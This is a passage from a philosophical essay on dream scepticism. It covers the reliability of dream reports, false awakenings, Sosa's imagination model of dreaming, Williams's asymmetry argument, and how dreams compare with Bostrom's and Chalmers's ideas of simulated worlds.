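Locke added that we are as certain of the things around us as our happiness and misery require. If a furnace burns us, we have enough reason to keep away from it. The same would hold in an ancestor simulation, where a furnace would have to hurt as much as the original did. Pain can help people tell whether they are awake or dreaming, but not whether they are simulated.

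### Whether to trust dream reports

Apart from the eye recordings, all this evidence depends on what people say after they wake up. People forget most of their dreams, and they may remember strange ones better than dull ones. They are also more likely to tell a friend about a dream of a flying horse than one of a trip to the shops. Windt, in *Sleeping Brains, Conscious Minds*, warns that the dreams people remember give a "highly selective view" of the night. This selection would make dreams seem less like waking life than they are.

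Collecting dreams systematically reduces the problem. Domhoff (1998) cites studies in several countries that found few or no differences between dreams the same people reported at home and in a laboratory. He also says that content changes little from one period of REM sleep to the next, so it shouldn't matter that most home reports come from the end of the night. Petrova, by contrast, describes late-morning dreams as especially unusual and suggests that Kirberg and Windt's sample may have contained too many of them.

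Reconstruction could bias reports the other way. Rosen has argued that people partly fabricate their dream reports. If someone wakes with a jumble of images and turns it into a story, the report will be more orderly than the dream was, and dreams will seem more like waking life than they are. Nobody knows which of the two biases is larger.

The results also depend on how dream reports are scored. *The Persistent Paradox of Rapid Eye Movement Sleep (REMS)* explains that dreams from REM sleep are the most bizarre on a scale based on odd turns in the story. A scale that also counts hallucinations and extreme distress can rank dreams from sleep onset or deep sleep as the most bizarre. In *How You Measure Is What You Get*, 44 people rated the emotions in their own dreams for three weeks, and two judges rated the same dreams from the written reports. The judges' ratings differed strikingly from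 the dreamers' own. Dreamers may also be badly mistaken about basic features of their dreams. Schwitzgebel sees a sign of this in the shift in scientific opinion over whether people dream in colour or in black and white.

Windt thinks that these problems call for moderate distrust of particular dream reports but not for scepticism about all of them. She treats trust in reports given straight after waking as a default that dream science can't do without. The reports don't have to be complete, since someone can correctly report having had a detailed dream without remembering the details. A report of no dream deserves the same initial trust as a report of a dream.

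Dream reports are better evidence that people and places change in dreams than they are about fine visual detail. A person woken from a dream in which a train became a car is unlikely to be wrong about that. A minute later, they would find it much harder to say whether the train's seats had a pattern or they had only assumed so.

### False awakenings and false memories

Some dreams are hard to tell from waking life even when the dreamer has time to look around. In a false awakening, a person dreams of waking up, and perhaps of getting dressed and starting the day, before really waking. The room is familiar and may contain nothing strange. The dreamer seems to remember going to bed and then waking up, which explains how they got there. They may also remember an earlier dream and recognise it as one, which people normally do only when awake.

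False awakenings show that a dream can pass several of the usual tests at once, but not how often this happens. Elce and colleagues provide indirect evidence. Their participants had to record their dreams every morning, and one of the 16 features scored was any reference to the study, such as a dream of waking up and recording a dream. This feature averaged only 1.2 on a scale from 1 to 9 across dream and waking reports combined, so dreams of this kind must have been uncommon, although participants could have had other false awakenings.

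People with narcolepsy sometimes make the opposite mistake and take a past dream for a past event. Donjacour, Wamsley and colleagues (2014), in *Delusional confusion of dreaming and reality in narcolepsy*, interviewed 46 patients and 41 people without a sleep disorder. They asked about times when someone who was fully awake, not just briefly confused on waking, could not tell whether a memory came from a dream or felt sure that a dreamed event was real. Of the patients, 83% reported this, compared with 15% of the others. One man dreamt that a girl had drowned in a nearby lake and asked his wife to turn on the local news, expecting to hear about it. Another patient dreamt of having an affair and felt guilty until she met the supposed lover and realised that they had not seen each other for years.

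These patients may mistake dreams for real events because their dreams are unusually lifelike. They rated their dreams as more vivid than the other group did, but vividness did not distinguish the patients who had made such mistakes from those who had not. Only about eight patients had not, so the study could easily have missed a difference. Donjacour and colleagues also consider whether narcolepsy affects how the brain stores dreams, or how people identify where a memory came from. According to *Narcolepsy and emotional experience*, some research has found that patients are more often aware during a dream that it isn't real. The cases are therefore good evidence that people can remember a dream as a real event, but weaker evidence that the dream feels real at the time.

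The patients eventually realised their mistake when other waking experiences contradicted the dream. Several had dreamt that a parent, child or pet had died, and believed it until the person or animal turned up alive. One had already made a phone call about the funeral.

### Pascal's artisan

Blaise Pascal thought, in the *Pensées* (1670), that if we dreamt the same thing every night, it would affect us as much as the things we see every day. An artisan who dreamt for twelve hours every night that he was a king would be almost as happy as a king who dreamt for just as long that he was an artisan. Actual dreams affect us less because they differ from one another and keep changing. Waking life changes too, but less abruptly, and when it changes a lot, as on a journey, people say they feel as if they are dreaming.

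In Pascal's example, an artisan dreams every night that he is a king. By the hundredth night he would take his kingdom seriously, even if the dream were no more vivid than an ordinary one. The example separates what a moment is like from how well many moments fit together. Dreams come close to waking life in sensory detail, though probably not in pain. They fall much further short in continuity, such as whether a friend remains the same person and whether today follows from yesterday.

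How orderly the artisan's dreams are depends on what it means to dream the same thing. If he relives the same twelve hours each night, his reign never gets past its first day. If each night continues from the last, with the courtiers a day older and yesterday's decrees in force, he has a second life as orderly as his first, and he can't use the coherence test to tell which of them is the dream. Recurring dreams don't usually continue in this way. Valli and Revonsuo say that these dreams usually repeat a theme with different details, and that some repeat the same content. But in interviews for *The burden of narcolepsy symptoms from patients' perspective*, some people with narcolepsy described dreams whose story continued after they had woken up and fallen asleep again.

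If both dreams continue in this way, Pascal's two men have much the same experiences. Each spends twelve hours a day as a king and twelve as an artisan, and they differ only in which half they dream. Order can be good evidence that someone is not in an ordinary dream, but neither man could use it to tell whether his kingdom or his workshop is real.

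## Whether dreamers believe what they dream

Some philosophers think Pascal's artisan only imagines every night that he is a king, although it seems natural to say he believes it. Unlike Malcolm, they accept that sleepers have experiences, but they deny that dreamers believe what they dream. If they are right, nobody has ever falsely believed in a dream that they were awake, and a person who believes they are awake may have no reason to worry that they are dreaming.

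### Hallucinating or imagining

In *Content determination in dreams supports the imagination theory* (2024), Gregory gives the example of a dream about geese flying overhead. On the standard view, the dreamer hallucinates geese, which is like seeing them, and believes that they are there. On the imagination model, the dreamer pictures geese and imagines that they are there, much as the reader of a ghost story imagines that a house is haunted without believing it.

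Each view makes one claim about experience and another about belief, so a philosopher can accept one view's claim about experience and the other's claim about belief. Colin McGinn thinks that dreamers have mental images but real beliefs, and Petkovic (2010) agrees. Sosa (2005), in *Sueños y filosofía*, argued that to dream is to imagine, and Jonathan Ichikawa has defended both claims of this model. The claim about belief matters more for dream scepticism, because Descartes worries that he *believes* he is by the fire when he is in bed.

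The standard view fits the way people talk about dreams. They say they saw a train and thought they were late, not that they pictured a train. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ichikawa replies that most people have never considered the question and might find the imagination model plausible if they did. Austin thought that people can safely use ordinary words for dreams because everyone knows how much dreams differ from waking life.

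Dreamers also feel fear, which seems to require a belief that they are in danger. But people feel fear at horror films too, and some defenders of the imagination model compare dreaming with being lost in a film, a novel or a vivid daydream. Windt objects to this comparison in *Dream deception, cognitive corruption, and insight in dreams*. Lucid dreamers know they are in bed, yet the dream seems to be happening around them, here and now. So the feeling of being present in a dream can't come only from getting carried away by a story.

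Daydreams pose a further problem for the imagination model. People hardly ever mistake a daydream for reality, so it is unclear why they would mistake what they imagine at night for reality. The philosopher Kendall Walton answers that dreamers cannot consciously direct their dreams, which makes dreams more compelling than daydreams. A blog post, *dreams and sensations* (2004), objects that dreams should then feel less real when the dreamer has more control, whereas lucid dreams seem even more real than ordinary ones.

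Some people also reject the model altogether because we don't usually control our dreams, whereas imagining is usually something we do. Ichikawa argues that because lucid dreamers can control their dreams, dreams are subject to the will even when nobody is deliberately steering them. The philosopher Cecily Whiteley thinks aphantasia is a problem for this reply, because people with the condition cannot form mental images at will, but many still have visual dreams. She suggests that defenders of the model should treat dreaming as an involuntary kind of imagining. This version seems better, since daydreams also often begin and drift without any decision.

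In favour of the imagination model, Gregory points out that things can seem true in a dream without the dreamer seeing or hearing them. A dreamer may just know, for example, that a stranger is their sister. Dreams can also skip long stretches of time, as stories do when we imagine them while awake. Both features are easy to explain if dreaming is imagining. But the standard view can explain them too, if dreamers acquire false beliefs and false memories that don't come from anything they seem to perceive.

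Sosa's main argument about belief is that dreams constantly contradict what people believe about their lives, so people who believed their dreams would be wildly irrational every night. Imagining a world of fairies and ogres doesn't make a person inconsistent, and Sosa thinks dreaming doesn't either. Ichikawa adds that dream beliefs don't function as beliefs. They have no connection with perception, they don't lead the sleeper to act, and the dreamer adopts and abandons them without weighing any evidence.

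These arguments are suggestive but not decisive. People with a high fever may have beliefs that contradict what they normally think, and we don't usually conclude that they have no beliefs. As for action, sleepers whose muscles have gone limp could hardly act on a belief even if they had one, and people with REM sleep behaviour disorder do seem to act on their dreams.

### Sosa's answer to the sceptic

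Suppose Sosa is right about belief. Someone who wonders whether they are awake can affirm that they are, deny it, or suspend judgement. If they really deny it, they are wrong, because only a waking person can really deny anything. If they suspend judgement, they miss a chance to be right. If they really affirm it, they must be awake, so they are right. Sosa concludes that affirming it is the only option without a defect. He therefore thinks "I am awake" has the same special status as Descartes's "I think", which nobody can deny without thinking.

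Sosa also puts the point in terms of safety. A belief is safe if it would probably be true in any similar situation in which the person held it. If dreamers often believed they were awake, that belief would be unsafe, but on the imagination model they never believe it.

Sosa admits that the model at first strengthens the sceptic's case. Descartes doubted that he saw a fire, but not that he thought he saw one. If dreamers only imagine having thoughts and experiences, the possibility that he was dreaming seems to cast doubt on that too.

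This is close to the objection Ichikawa raised in 2008. He accepted that dreamers imagine what they dream and don't believe it, but denied that this protects anyone from deception. If dreamers take their imaginings for beliefs, their dreams deceive them about their own minds. A person who seems to affirm that they are awake then has to ask whether they are really affirming it or only imagining that they affirm it. García (2009), in *Sosa's Responses to Dreaming Skepticism*, similarly argues that being deceived doesn't require a false belief. Sosa grants that dreamers consciously assent to false propositions, though he doesn't count this as belief, and such assent could be enough to deceive them.

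Soteriou (2017), in *Dreams, agency, and judgement*, raises a different objection. "I am awake" would be as secure as "I think" only if the imagination model were obviously true to anyone who reflects on it. The model is disputed, so it can't give Descartes the certainty he wanted. Soteriou names several philosophers who question whether the model answers the sceptic, including Ballantyne and Evans, who replied to Sosa in 2010.

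Lucid dreams make even the basic claim doubtful. A lucid dreamer seems to know that they are dreaming, and knowing something normally involves believing it. Cowan (2024), in *Getting lucid about lucid dreaming*, defends the imagination model by arguing that lucid dreams contain non-dreaming states as well as dreaming ones. This may save the claim that dreaming itself is imagining, but it doesn't help Sosa. If a real belief can accompany a dream, having one does not prove that one is awake. Sosa would need to explain why sleepers can believe that they are dreaming but never that they are awake.

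The only part of Sosa's answer that still stands is the conditional claim that if dreamers never really affirm anything, then a person who really affirms that they are awake is right. That may be true, but it doesn't reassure someone who cannot tell whether they are affirming something or imagining it. On the imagination model, dreamers are wrong about the state of their own mind rather than about the room around them.

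It would also be odd if the model removed the problem completely. Soteriou points out that if dreamers had no beliefs, they wouldn't even know what they were dreaming about. Dreaming would be much like dreamless sleep, and hardly anyone worries that they may be in dreamless sleep now. He therefore suggests a version of the model in which dreamers have some real beliefs about what they are dreaming but have lost control of their thinking. They cannot judge or decide anything, though they may imagine doing so. When people are awake, they usually know that they are imagining because they are directing their thoughts. Dreamers lose this knowledge along with the control, which would explain why people mistake dreams, but not daydreams, for reality.

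On this version, a dreamer suffers a kind of mental paralysis while seeming to think freely. Soteriou argues that a sceptic cannot use this to make people doubt their control over their own thoughts, because examining one's beliefs and withholding assent already requires such control. A dreamer who only seemed to do these things would not be raising a doubt, but might not notice the difference. So Soteriou's reply works only if a waking person can know they are thinking freely, even though a dreamer in the same apparent position would be wrong to think so.

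### What a dreamer cannot tell

The philosopher Bernard Williams defended this kind of difference between waking people and dreamers in his 1978 book on Descartes. He noted that being able to tell *whether* something is so seems to require two abilities, telling that it is so when it is and telling that it isn't when it isn't. A person can have one without the other. Living people can tell that they are alive, even though dead people cannot tell that they are dead. Likewise, Williams thought that although dreamers can rarely if ever tell that they are dreaming, it doesn't follow that waking people cannot tell that they are awake.

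His examples show that the inference is invalid, though they resemble dreaming to different degrees:

| State | Can people in it usually tell that they are in it? | Can it seem to them that they are not in it? |
|---|---|---|
| Being dead | No | No |
| Dreamless sleep | No | No |
| Being very drunk | Often not | Yes |
| Dreaming | Rarely | Yes |

In dreamless sleep, nothing seems to be the case, so a waking person has no false appearance to confuse with their own situation. Drunkenness is a much fairer comparison, because drunk people may feel sober. It still supports Williams, since sober people can tell that they are sober.

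Williams thought that dreamers, like people who are very drunk or drugged, cannot reach rational conclusions. He rejected the idea that a dreamer reasons normally and gets the wrong answer only because the dream is so convincing. Sosa doubts the comparison, because a drugged person is at least partly responsible for what they do, whereas nobody is at all to blame for stealing something in a dream. Soteriou replies that someone who was drugged through no fault of their own might not be responsible either. That seems right, and in any case Williams needs to claim only that dreaming and intoxication both damage judgement.

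The asymmetry answers a sceptic who says, "You couldn't tell if you were dreaming, so you can't tell now." But it doesn't explain how a waking person can tell. A sober person can check that they are sober by remembering that they drank only water, walking in a straight line or asking a friend. If waking people know that they are awake, it is presumably through something dreamers lack, such as a clear head.

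### Reasoning as a sign of being awake

Grundmann suggests that noticing one's own critical reflection is good evidence of being awake, which would fill this gap. Unlike Sosa, he doesn't need to show that dreamers have no beliefs, only that they seldom think critically. Elce and colleagues found that dream reports contain much less reasoning than waking reports, which supports his view.

Some dreamers do ask whether they are dreaming, however, and get it wrong. In *Dreams vs. Argumentum ad Lapidem*, Brian Tomasik describes a dream from 2013 in which a friend remarked that people who harvest hay don't like their jobs. Ten minutes later they arrived at a house with the opposite claim carved on a wooden sign. He was amazed and wondered whether he was dreaming, since that would explain the coincidence. He decided he wasn't, because dreams are fuzzier and the wooden porch under him felt completely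 solid. He reluctantly conceded that he should at least raise the probability that he was dreaming, but he still doubted it, and then he woke up.

Much of Tomasik's reasoning in this dream was strikingly good. He noticed a strange event, thought of an explanation, looked for evidence against it and adjusted his confidence. His mistake was to trust the feel of the porch. If he had used Grundmann's criterion, he would have noticed that he was reflecting critically and concluded that he was awake.

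In other dreams his reasoning was worse. In a 2016 dream, he told an old friend sarcastically that he sometimes dreamt of meeting old friends and then woke up, because he was sure that this meeting was real. In a dream two years later, he saw a cat turn into a toy and asked himself how this could happen "given that this is obviously not a dream". He supposed that the real cat was hiding.

Windt describes similar cases, which she calls prelucid dreams. Dreamers wonder whether they are dreaming and either reach no conclusion or decide that they are awake, sometimes for absurd reasons. One might decide that they must be awake because they are giving a speech in their underpants, or because they can fly. Such dreamers feel that they are reasoning perfectly well. Even lucid dreamers can have lapses in reasoning, for example when they write down the details of a dream while still dreaming so that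 they will remember them after waking.

Windt concludes that thinking in dreams is often corrupted rather than absent, and that dreams deceive people about their own rationality as well as their surroundings. This is a serious problem for Grundmann because it suggests that when people look inward, they may notice only the *feeling* of thinking critically. Defenders of the imagination model could say that Tomasik merely imagined weighing the evidence, but that wouldn't help Grundmann either. If people can imagine reflecting critically without realising that they are imagining it, seeming to reflect doesn't prove that they are awake.

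Tomasik also had a dream in which he reasoned well and reached the right answer. Several odd coincidences made him suspect he was dreaming, and he thought of testing this with a difficult calculation. He realised the test might fail because he could dream he had got the sum right. He kept looking for a better test until his mother smiled and he saw that her teeth were orange. He concluded that he was dreaming and woke himself up.

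A handful of dreams from someone interested in the question show that Grundmann's criterion is fallible, but not how often people reason like this in their sleep. The criterion may still provide good evidence if critical thinking is much more common awake than asleep. The evidence should be better when the thinking involves several steps that the person can check. A vague sense of being clear-headed is much weaker evidence, since dreamers often have that too.

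### When imagining feels like believing

Windt agrees with Sosa and Ichikawa that dreams do not typically reproduce waking experience. She treats dreaming as a kind of state that needs its own description, not simply as hallucinating or imagining. But she denies that this answers the sceptic. Even if dream beliefs aren't real beliefs, they feel like beliefs, which is enough to create a problem. She argues that if any dreams convince people they are awake, however rare, nobody can ever be sure of being awake.

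Ichikawa, in *Cartesian Epistemology without Cartesian Dreams?*, gives two replies. One is that Windt makes the mistake Williams warned against. Dreamers may be unable to distinguish their state from being awake, but whether someone can distinguish two states depends on their abilities and situation, which differ between dreamers and waking people. Ichikawa too uses the example of drunkenness, and he borrows another from Sosa, in which a person killed by a truck this morning could not know it, but a living reader can know that it didn't happen to them.

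In his other reply, Ichikawa says he thinks a belief can itself be evidence. Windt assumes that a person has only the way things feel to go on, and therefore that a real belief and an imagined one that feels the same provide equal evidence. Ichikawa likewise thinks that seeing something provides more evidence than merely seeming to see it. A person can see that a plane has landed only if it has landed. It would be very sceptical to conclude that nobody can know whether they have seen a plane land just because someone else might wrongly think they had.

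Ichikawa later became much more sympathetic to Sosa's answer than he was in 2008. He had objected that people may be unable to tell belief from imagining, but he now stresses that a dreamer's inability to do so need not affect someone who is awake.

Ichikawa seems right that Windt's conclusion doesn't follow, since occasional failures in dreams do not show that waking people never know they are awake. But Windt's cases still matter to anyone who wants a reliable test, because Tomasik on his dream porch and a waking person on a real one could both conclude that they can tell they are awake. Whether the waking person should be more confident than the dreamer depends on the dispute about evidence. If seeing a porch is better evidence than seeming to see one, the waking person should be more confident. If all that counts is how things seem, they should be more confident only to the extent that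 dreams and waking life seem different.

### Why simulated people are another matter

Most of these answers rely on something being wrong with the dreamer's mind. A simulated person in Bostrom's argument has a mind that works normally, because the computer copies a human brain in fine detail. Their beliefs would also pass the tests that Ichikawa thinks dream beliefs fail, because the person would form beliefs by looking around their world, act on them and revise them when something unexpected happened.

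So even if Sosa is right that anyone who really affirms that they are awake is awake, this gives them no reason to think they aren't simulated, since simulated people can be awake too. Grundmann's criterion doesn't help either, because critical reflection would be as common in a faithful ancestor simulation as it was in the original history.

Williams's logical point also applies to simulation. Even if simulated people could not tell that they were simulated, it would not follow that unsimulated people cannot tell that they are unsimulated. But drunkenness and dreaming both impair judgement, which explains why people in those states do worse than others at telling what state they are in. Simulated people have no such impairment, so an unsimulated person would need some other advantage. Ichikawa's view of evidence might supply one, if an unsimulated person sees a physical table where a simulated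 person only seems to. Even so, someone with good reason to think that most people with experiences like theirs were simulated would also have reason to doubt that they were seeing a physical table. A simulated philosopher could follow Sosa's argument, correctly conclude that she was awake, and be no closer to knowing whether a computer was producing her world.

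## Dreams as the brain's simulations, and what a designed world adds

Many dream researchers say that the sleeping brain simulates a world every night and the dreamer lives in it. Bostrom uses the word "simulation" for computations that nobody has run yet. If he and the dream researchers mean the same thing, then everyone has already lived in a simulation, and dreams are actual examples of the simulations in his argument.

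### A model of the world inside the head

In 1991 the neuroscientists Rodolfo Llinás and Denis Paré suggested that waking consciousness is closely related to dreaming. They argued that the brain produces experience through its own activity, awake or asleep. The senses constrain this activity when we are awake, so that it matches the surroundings well enough for survival, but constrain it little when we dream. Their main evidence was anatomical: both states use the same loops between the cortex and the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain. They said little about what dreams are like.

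Since 1995, Revonsuo has described consciousness as a virtual reality in the brain, a model of a world with a model of the self at its centre. When someone looks at a tree, their experience is part of this model, and light from the tree keeps the model accurate. Someone who dreams of a tree has the same kind of experience without the light. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who defends a similar view, adds that people take the model for the world, whether they are awake or dreaming.

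The brain has to put each object together from features such as colour, shape and movement. Revonsuo thinks it sometimes puts them together wrongly in sleep, which may explain why some people and things in dreams have bizarre combinations of features.

Windt's 2010 definition of dreaming is narrower than everyday usage. She called dreams "immersive spatiotemporal hallucinations", meaning that the sleeper must feel present in a scene, from a first-person point of view, at a time that seems to be now and seems to pass. A story, strong emotions and other characters are optional. Someone who wakes with only the thought that the rent is due was not dreaming in this sense, so a researcher using the definition has reason to leave that report out of a count of dreams.

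Revonsuo wrote in 2019 that dream researchers had widely adopted the idea of world-simulation, though nobody could yet explain how activity in neurons gives rise to an experienced world. Researchers also disagree about what the simulation is for. *We Might Rehearse For Life in the VR of Dreams*, from the International Association for the Study of Dreams, describes threat simulation theory, which holds that frightening events in waking life supply the material for dreams in which people practise recognising and escaping danger. Its supporters point out that dreams often contain threats, which gives dreamers something to practise on but doesn't show that they get better at escaping.

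A related theory is that dreamers rehearse dealing with other people. *Are dreams social simulations?* (Domhoff and Schneider, 2018) compares this theory with the view that dreaming is an intense form of mind wandering that acts out personal concerns. Both views describe dreaming as a kind of simulation, so the dispute is mostly about what the simulation does for the dreamer.

When these researchers call dreams simulations, they mean that a brain produces something that resembles a world and feels like one. This doesn't require a computer or imply that silicon could do the same. Godfrey-Smith, who thinks experience depends on real electrical oscillations, could accept all of it. Dreams also have no designer. If threat simulation theory is right, natural selection favoured brains that dream of danger, but nobody chose the pursuer in a particular dream. One brain produces both the scene and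 the experience of it, so no second mind is running the dream.

The theory can't show that we live in a simulation in Bostrom's sense, because it applies equally to unsimulated people who are awake. When such a person looks out of a window, their experience is part of a model in their brain, but the window also exists outside their brain. A dreamer has a model but no surroundings that match it. A designed world mainly adds surroundings to what a dream has. A person in an ancestor simulation would have a simulated brain with its own model of the world, and simulated surroundings outside that brain, which the model could get right or wrong.

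Revonsuo also uses dreams to argue against philosophers who think that experience partly consists in interaction between a body and its surroundings. Dreamers have rich experiences while lying still and responding to almost nothing. But dreams are weak evidence about Bostrom's simulated people, who never had biological bodies, because dreamers have had years of waking interaction with their surroundings.

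### Who makes the world and who lives in it

Designed worlds and dreams can differ in what produces them, whether stable laws govern them, whether they continue when nobody is looking, whether the other people in them are conscious, and whether their inhabitants also exist outside them.

Schwitzgebel (2024), in *Let's Hope We're Not Living in a Simulation*, says that a simulation presumably needs a simulator. If a mindless swamp plant had produced our world as a side effect of digestion, that would not be the simulation hypothesis. A dream is more like the swamp plant's world, since a brain produces it without anyone deciding what should be in it. Lucid dreamers are a partial exception, because they can sometimes steer their dreams.

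A designed world raises a moral problem that nightmares don't, because nobody chooses to put a dreamer through a nightmare. Schwitzgebel argues that anyone able to create our world could probably intervene in it, for example by giving Hitler a heart attack, so the simulators would be cruel, grossly irresponsible or, if they couldn't intervene, pathetic. Chalmers replies that this is the old problem of evil, which arises for any creator, and that an imperfect creator might also give us hope of an afterlife.

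A designer also has purposes that we can reason from. For example, we can ask whether historians would want to simulate the twenty-first century, or whether an ethics committee would let them. Evolution may explain why people dream of danger, but a particular dream has no designer whose plans would explain why it is set in a railway station.

Another difference concerns other people. Revonsuo observes that dream characters seem independent of us, and that we talk with them as if they were. Few people think these characters have experiences of their own, and nobody has evidence that they do. But such evidence would be hard to get even if they did, because a dream character can't wake up and report its experiences.

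In *Is there paradox with infinite space?*, the physicist D. H. Coule uses dreams to argue against Bostrom's simulation argument. He says that a dream is a simulation in his mind, and that as far as he knows the people in it don't truly exist. He concludes that the people in a future computer simulation needn't be conscious either, and that Bostrom must be imagining something more extreme, a device that creates minds.

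Coule is right that simulating a person doesn't automatically create a mind. But Bostrom's simulations copy people's brains, whereas someone who dreams of their sister doesn't copy her brain. The dreamer produces her face, her voice and a few remarks, and is usually too uncritical to notice if the remarks make no sense. Dream characters are therefore a good model for the less detailed figures that simulators might use to fill a crowd, but a poor one for Bostrom's simulated people. Dream characters can't settle whether a detailed copy of a brain would be conscious, because that depends on substrate independence.

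Sommers points out that a dreamer has a self beyond the dream, while a simulated person need not have one. A dreamer wakes up with a body in bed and a life that began long before the dream, but the inhabitants of an ancestor simulation have nowhere to wake up when it ends. Films can obscure this difference. In *The Matrix*, Neo has a biological body outside the simulation and wakes up in it, so his position is more like a dreamer's.

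Chalmers expects simulations that contain their inhabitants' whole minds to be more numerous than the kind in the film, because nobody has to look after any bodies. Summers and Arvan (2021), in *Two New Doubts About Simulation Arguments*, think such simulations may be impossible on some theories of consciousness. One is panpsychism, the view that consciousness is a basic feature of matter. If it is true, they argue, the only way to live in a simulation may be as a brain in a vat. Each simulated life would then have a self outside the simulation, as a dream has a dreamer outside it, but each would also need a real brain.

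### Laws, and rooms with nobody in them

In the simplest kind of large simulation, the simulators write a few laws of nature and start the world, which takes a lot of work, but the world then runs without their help. A dream has no such laws. A cup that slips from the dreamer's hand may well fall, since the dreamer has seen cups fall before, but nothing in the dream requires it to.

Ice left in a waking person's kitchen melts while they are out, but there is no reason to think a dreamed kitchen carries on after the dreamer has left it. A simulated kitchen may not carry on either. In the *Online Appendices for Reality+*, Chalmers considers "shortcut simulations", which include only as much detail as somebody observes. If nobody watches a bowl of ice for a day, the program may need only the water's final temperature. If someone watches it melt, the program needs a model of the melting, and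 if someone films it for later study, it needs a far more detailed model.

These shortcuts are riskier with events that leave traces. A simplified hurricane would leave slightly different damage from a real one, and somebody might analyse it. Simulators could take more shortcuts if they controlled who observed what, and when. Chalmers also mentions computer scientist Julian Togelius's suggestion that quantum mechanics might be a sign of simulation. On some interpretations, physical facts become definite only when someone is conscious of them, as one would expect if a program worked out details only when needed. Chalmers doubts that this would save much effort, because the indefinite state might be just as hard to simulate as the definite one.

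A more extreme shortcut would be to simulate one room and create others as the inhabitant reaches them. Chalmers (2003), in *The Matrix as Metaphysics*, says that the simulators would presumably need a database of everything they had decided about the world so far. If someone left a cup on the kitchen table, it would have to be there when they came back, even if the kitchen had not been simulated in the meantime.

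Designed worlds and dreams may both leave the next room unsimulated when no one is observing it. The simulators' records would make the world look as if it had continued, whereas dreaming brains seem to keep poor records. A dreamer can look back at a page and find different words, or see a friend slowly become a coworker. If simulators saved effort by keeping poor records, their world would start to behave like a dream.

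### Tables that consist of bits

Chalmers argues that someone who has always lived in a simulation would be right about most things, though most people assume otherwise. In his view, living in a simulation like the one in *The Matrix* amounts to three claims being true: beings outside our space and time created the physical world, computation underlies its particles, and our minds lie outside it but interact with it. None of these claims implies that there are no tables. Many people believe that God made the world without doubting that their tables exist. The third claim doesn't apply to Bostrom's simulated people, because their minds are part of the computation too.

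Chalmers, in *Précis of Reality+*, summarises a further argument from his 2022 book:

1. Photons are whatever plays the role that photons play in physics.
2. In a simulation, digital entities play that role.
3. So if we live in a simulation, photons are digital entities, and they exist.

If the same holds for tables, a simulated person who believes a table is in front of them is right, though what it is made of may surprise them. The argument relies on structuralism, the view that physical theories describe how things relate to and affect one another, not what they are like underneath. Chalmers calls the conclusion simulation realism.

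Which of a simulated person's beliefs are true depends partly on how long they have been in the simulation. Chalmers imagines that someone put him into a simulation yesterday, where he flew to Las Vegas and is now in a casino. He is wrong about where he is, because he learned the name "Las Vegas" in the outside world and uses it for the city there. But he is right that he was born in Sydney. If someone had instead created him a moment ago inside a new simulation, with a full set of memories, he would be right about the table in front of him but wrong about his childhood.

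Chalmers compares an ordinary dream to the trip to Las Vegas. The dreamer is wrong about their surroundings but right about much of what they learned while awake. Sommers's point helps explain why, since the dreamer has a life outside the dream that those beliefs are about. But a dream can also supply false memories, such as of ten years in prison, so the dreamer may be wrong about the past too.

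### A table in a lifelong dream

This reasoning is different for someone who has always been dreaming, because they have no earlier waking life for their words to refer to. Chalmers compares them to the victim of Descartes's demon, except that an unnoticed part of their own mind takes the demon's place. If that part models the whole universe, the dreamer is in much the same position as someone in a complete simulation. If it models only the dreamer's surroundings, nearby objects exist but distant ones may not. Either way, he says, the table in front of the dreamer is real and consists of processes in the dreamer's mind. He takes the same view of lifelong dreams in chapter 24 of *Reality+*.

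In the online appendix to that chapter, Chalmers asks whether the events of a novel really take place in the head of its author or reader, and he thinks they usually don't. An author who works towards a fixed ending has something more like a script than a world. But if an author lets the story unfold in their mind as an open-ended simulation, as some may, its events could have at least "the limited mind-dependent reality of the events of ...".

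Chalmers seems to assume that dreams are interactive in this way, but perhaps some are not. If Soteriou is right that dreamers may only imagine making decisions, those decisions don't change what happens next, and the dream is closer to a script. Chalmers says that living through a scripted, immersive film would not be life in a simulation. Lucid dreams are better candidates for simulations, since people in them can choose to signal or answer a question.

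Even interactive dreams may lack much of the structure that Chalmers requires. He admits that nothing external would be real if our experiences were random and only happened to look orderly, partly because our experiences of a given object would have no common source. An ordinary dream is less chaotic, but it can have a similar defect. If the brain makes up a page at the first glance and again at the second, the two experiences have no common source in the dream, so by Chalmers's standard there may have been no page.

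A similar problem arises for space. In *The Simulation Hypothesis*, Chalmers says that space is whatever plays the role of space. Roughly, things move through it continuously, things that are closer together affect one another more, and things at a given distance tend to look that far away. A simulated world could have space in this sense even if the bits representing two neighbouring houses were far apart in the computer. In a dream, a person may be in a kitchen and then suddenly on a beach, so dreamed places play the role badly. A lifelong dream would have to be far more orderly than ordinary dreams before Chalmers's realism clearly applied to it.

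Some critics reject realism even for a perfect simulation. The philosopher Terry Horgan thinks a brain in a vat would be wrong about the space around it, because experience shows us what space is and nothing in the computer is like that. Chalmers answers that physics has already shown that our naive picture of space is wrong. Relativity rules out the absolute space we seem to see, but it is still true that the basketball player Michael Jordan is over six feet tall.

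Another critic, Christopher Peacocke, imagines a world with two dimensions of space in which sounds affect one another only if they are close in pitch. He says pitch would play part of the role of a third dimension but would not be space. Chalmers replies that if pitch had also always produced our experience of height or depth, we would say we had discovered what one dimension of space consists of. That seems plausible for someone who has known no other space, but it doesn't apply to an ordinary dreamer, who has known space while awake.

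Avnur's review of Chalmers's *Reality+* (2022) raises an objection that applies directly to dreams. Avnur imagines a sceptic who invents the word "tabby" for anything that plays the causal role of a table. The sceptic can know there is a tabby in the room without knowing whether an ordinary object, a simulator or a dream is causing the experience. Chalmers says we know there is a table, but on his view we still can't rule out any of these possibilities. Avnur concludes that the realist and the sceptic are ignorant of the same things but describe their ignorance differently.

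Chalmers fairly answers that people can know there are tables without knowing what tables ultimately consist of, since they knew about tables long before they knew about atoms. But Avnur is right that something important remains unknown, because whether someone's friends have any experiences depends greatly on whether a dreaming mind or a detailed simulation produces them. Chalmers suggests that other people would exist in some sense even if they weren't conscious. Avnur replies that this is no comfort, because anyone worried about other people cares whether they are conscious.

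In *Taking Simulation Seriously*, Crane objects that if simulated tables are real, then tables in the demon's mind must be real too. Chalmers accepts this. Crane thinks this commits Chalmers to a kind of idealism, in which how things appear can't differ radically from how they are, and he doubts that Chalmers can describe any case of complete deception. Random experiences seem to be such a case, but Crane is right that Chalmers leaves very little room for complete deception, since almost anything that reliably produces orderly experiences will count as a world.

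### Small simulations

Simulations can be small or brief, although the contrast so far has been between short, disorderly dreams and vast, orderly simulations. Schwitzgebel imagines a simulation that contains only you and what you can see around you, and that started five minutes ago and will end in another five. Another might contain a single city, a whole planet that began ten years ago, or billions of apparent people of whom only a few are conscious. In each case, much of what the inhabitants believe would be false.

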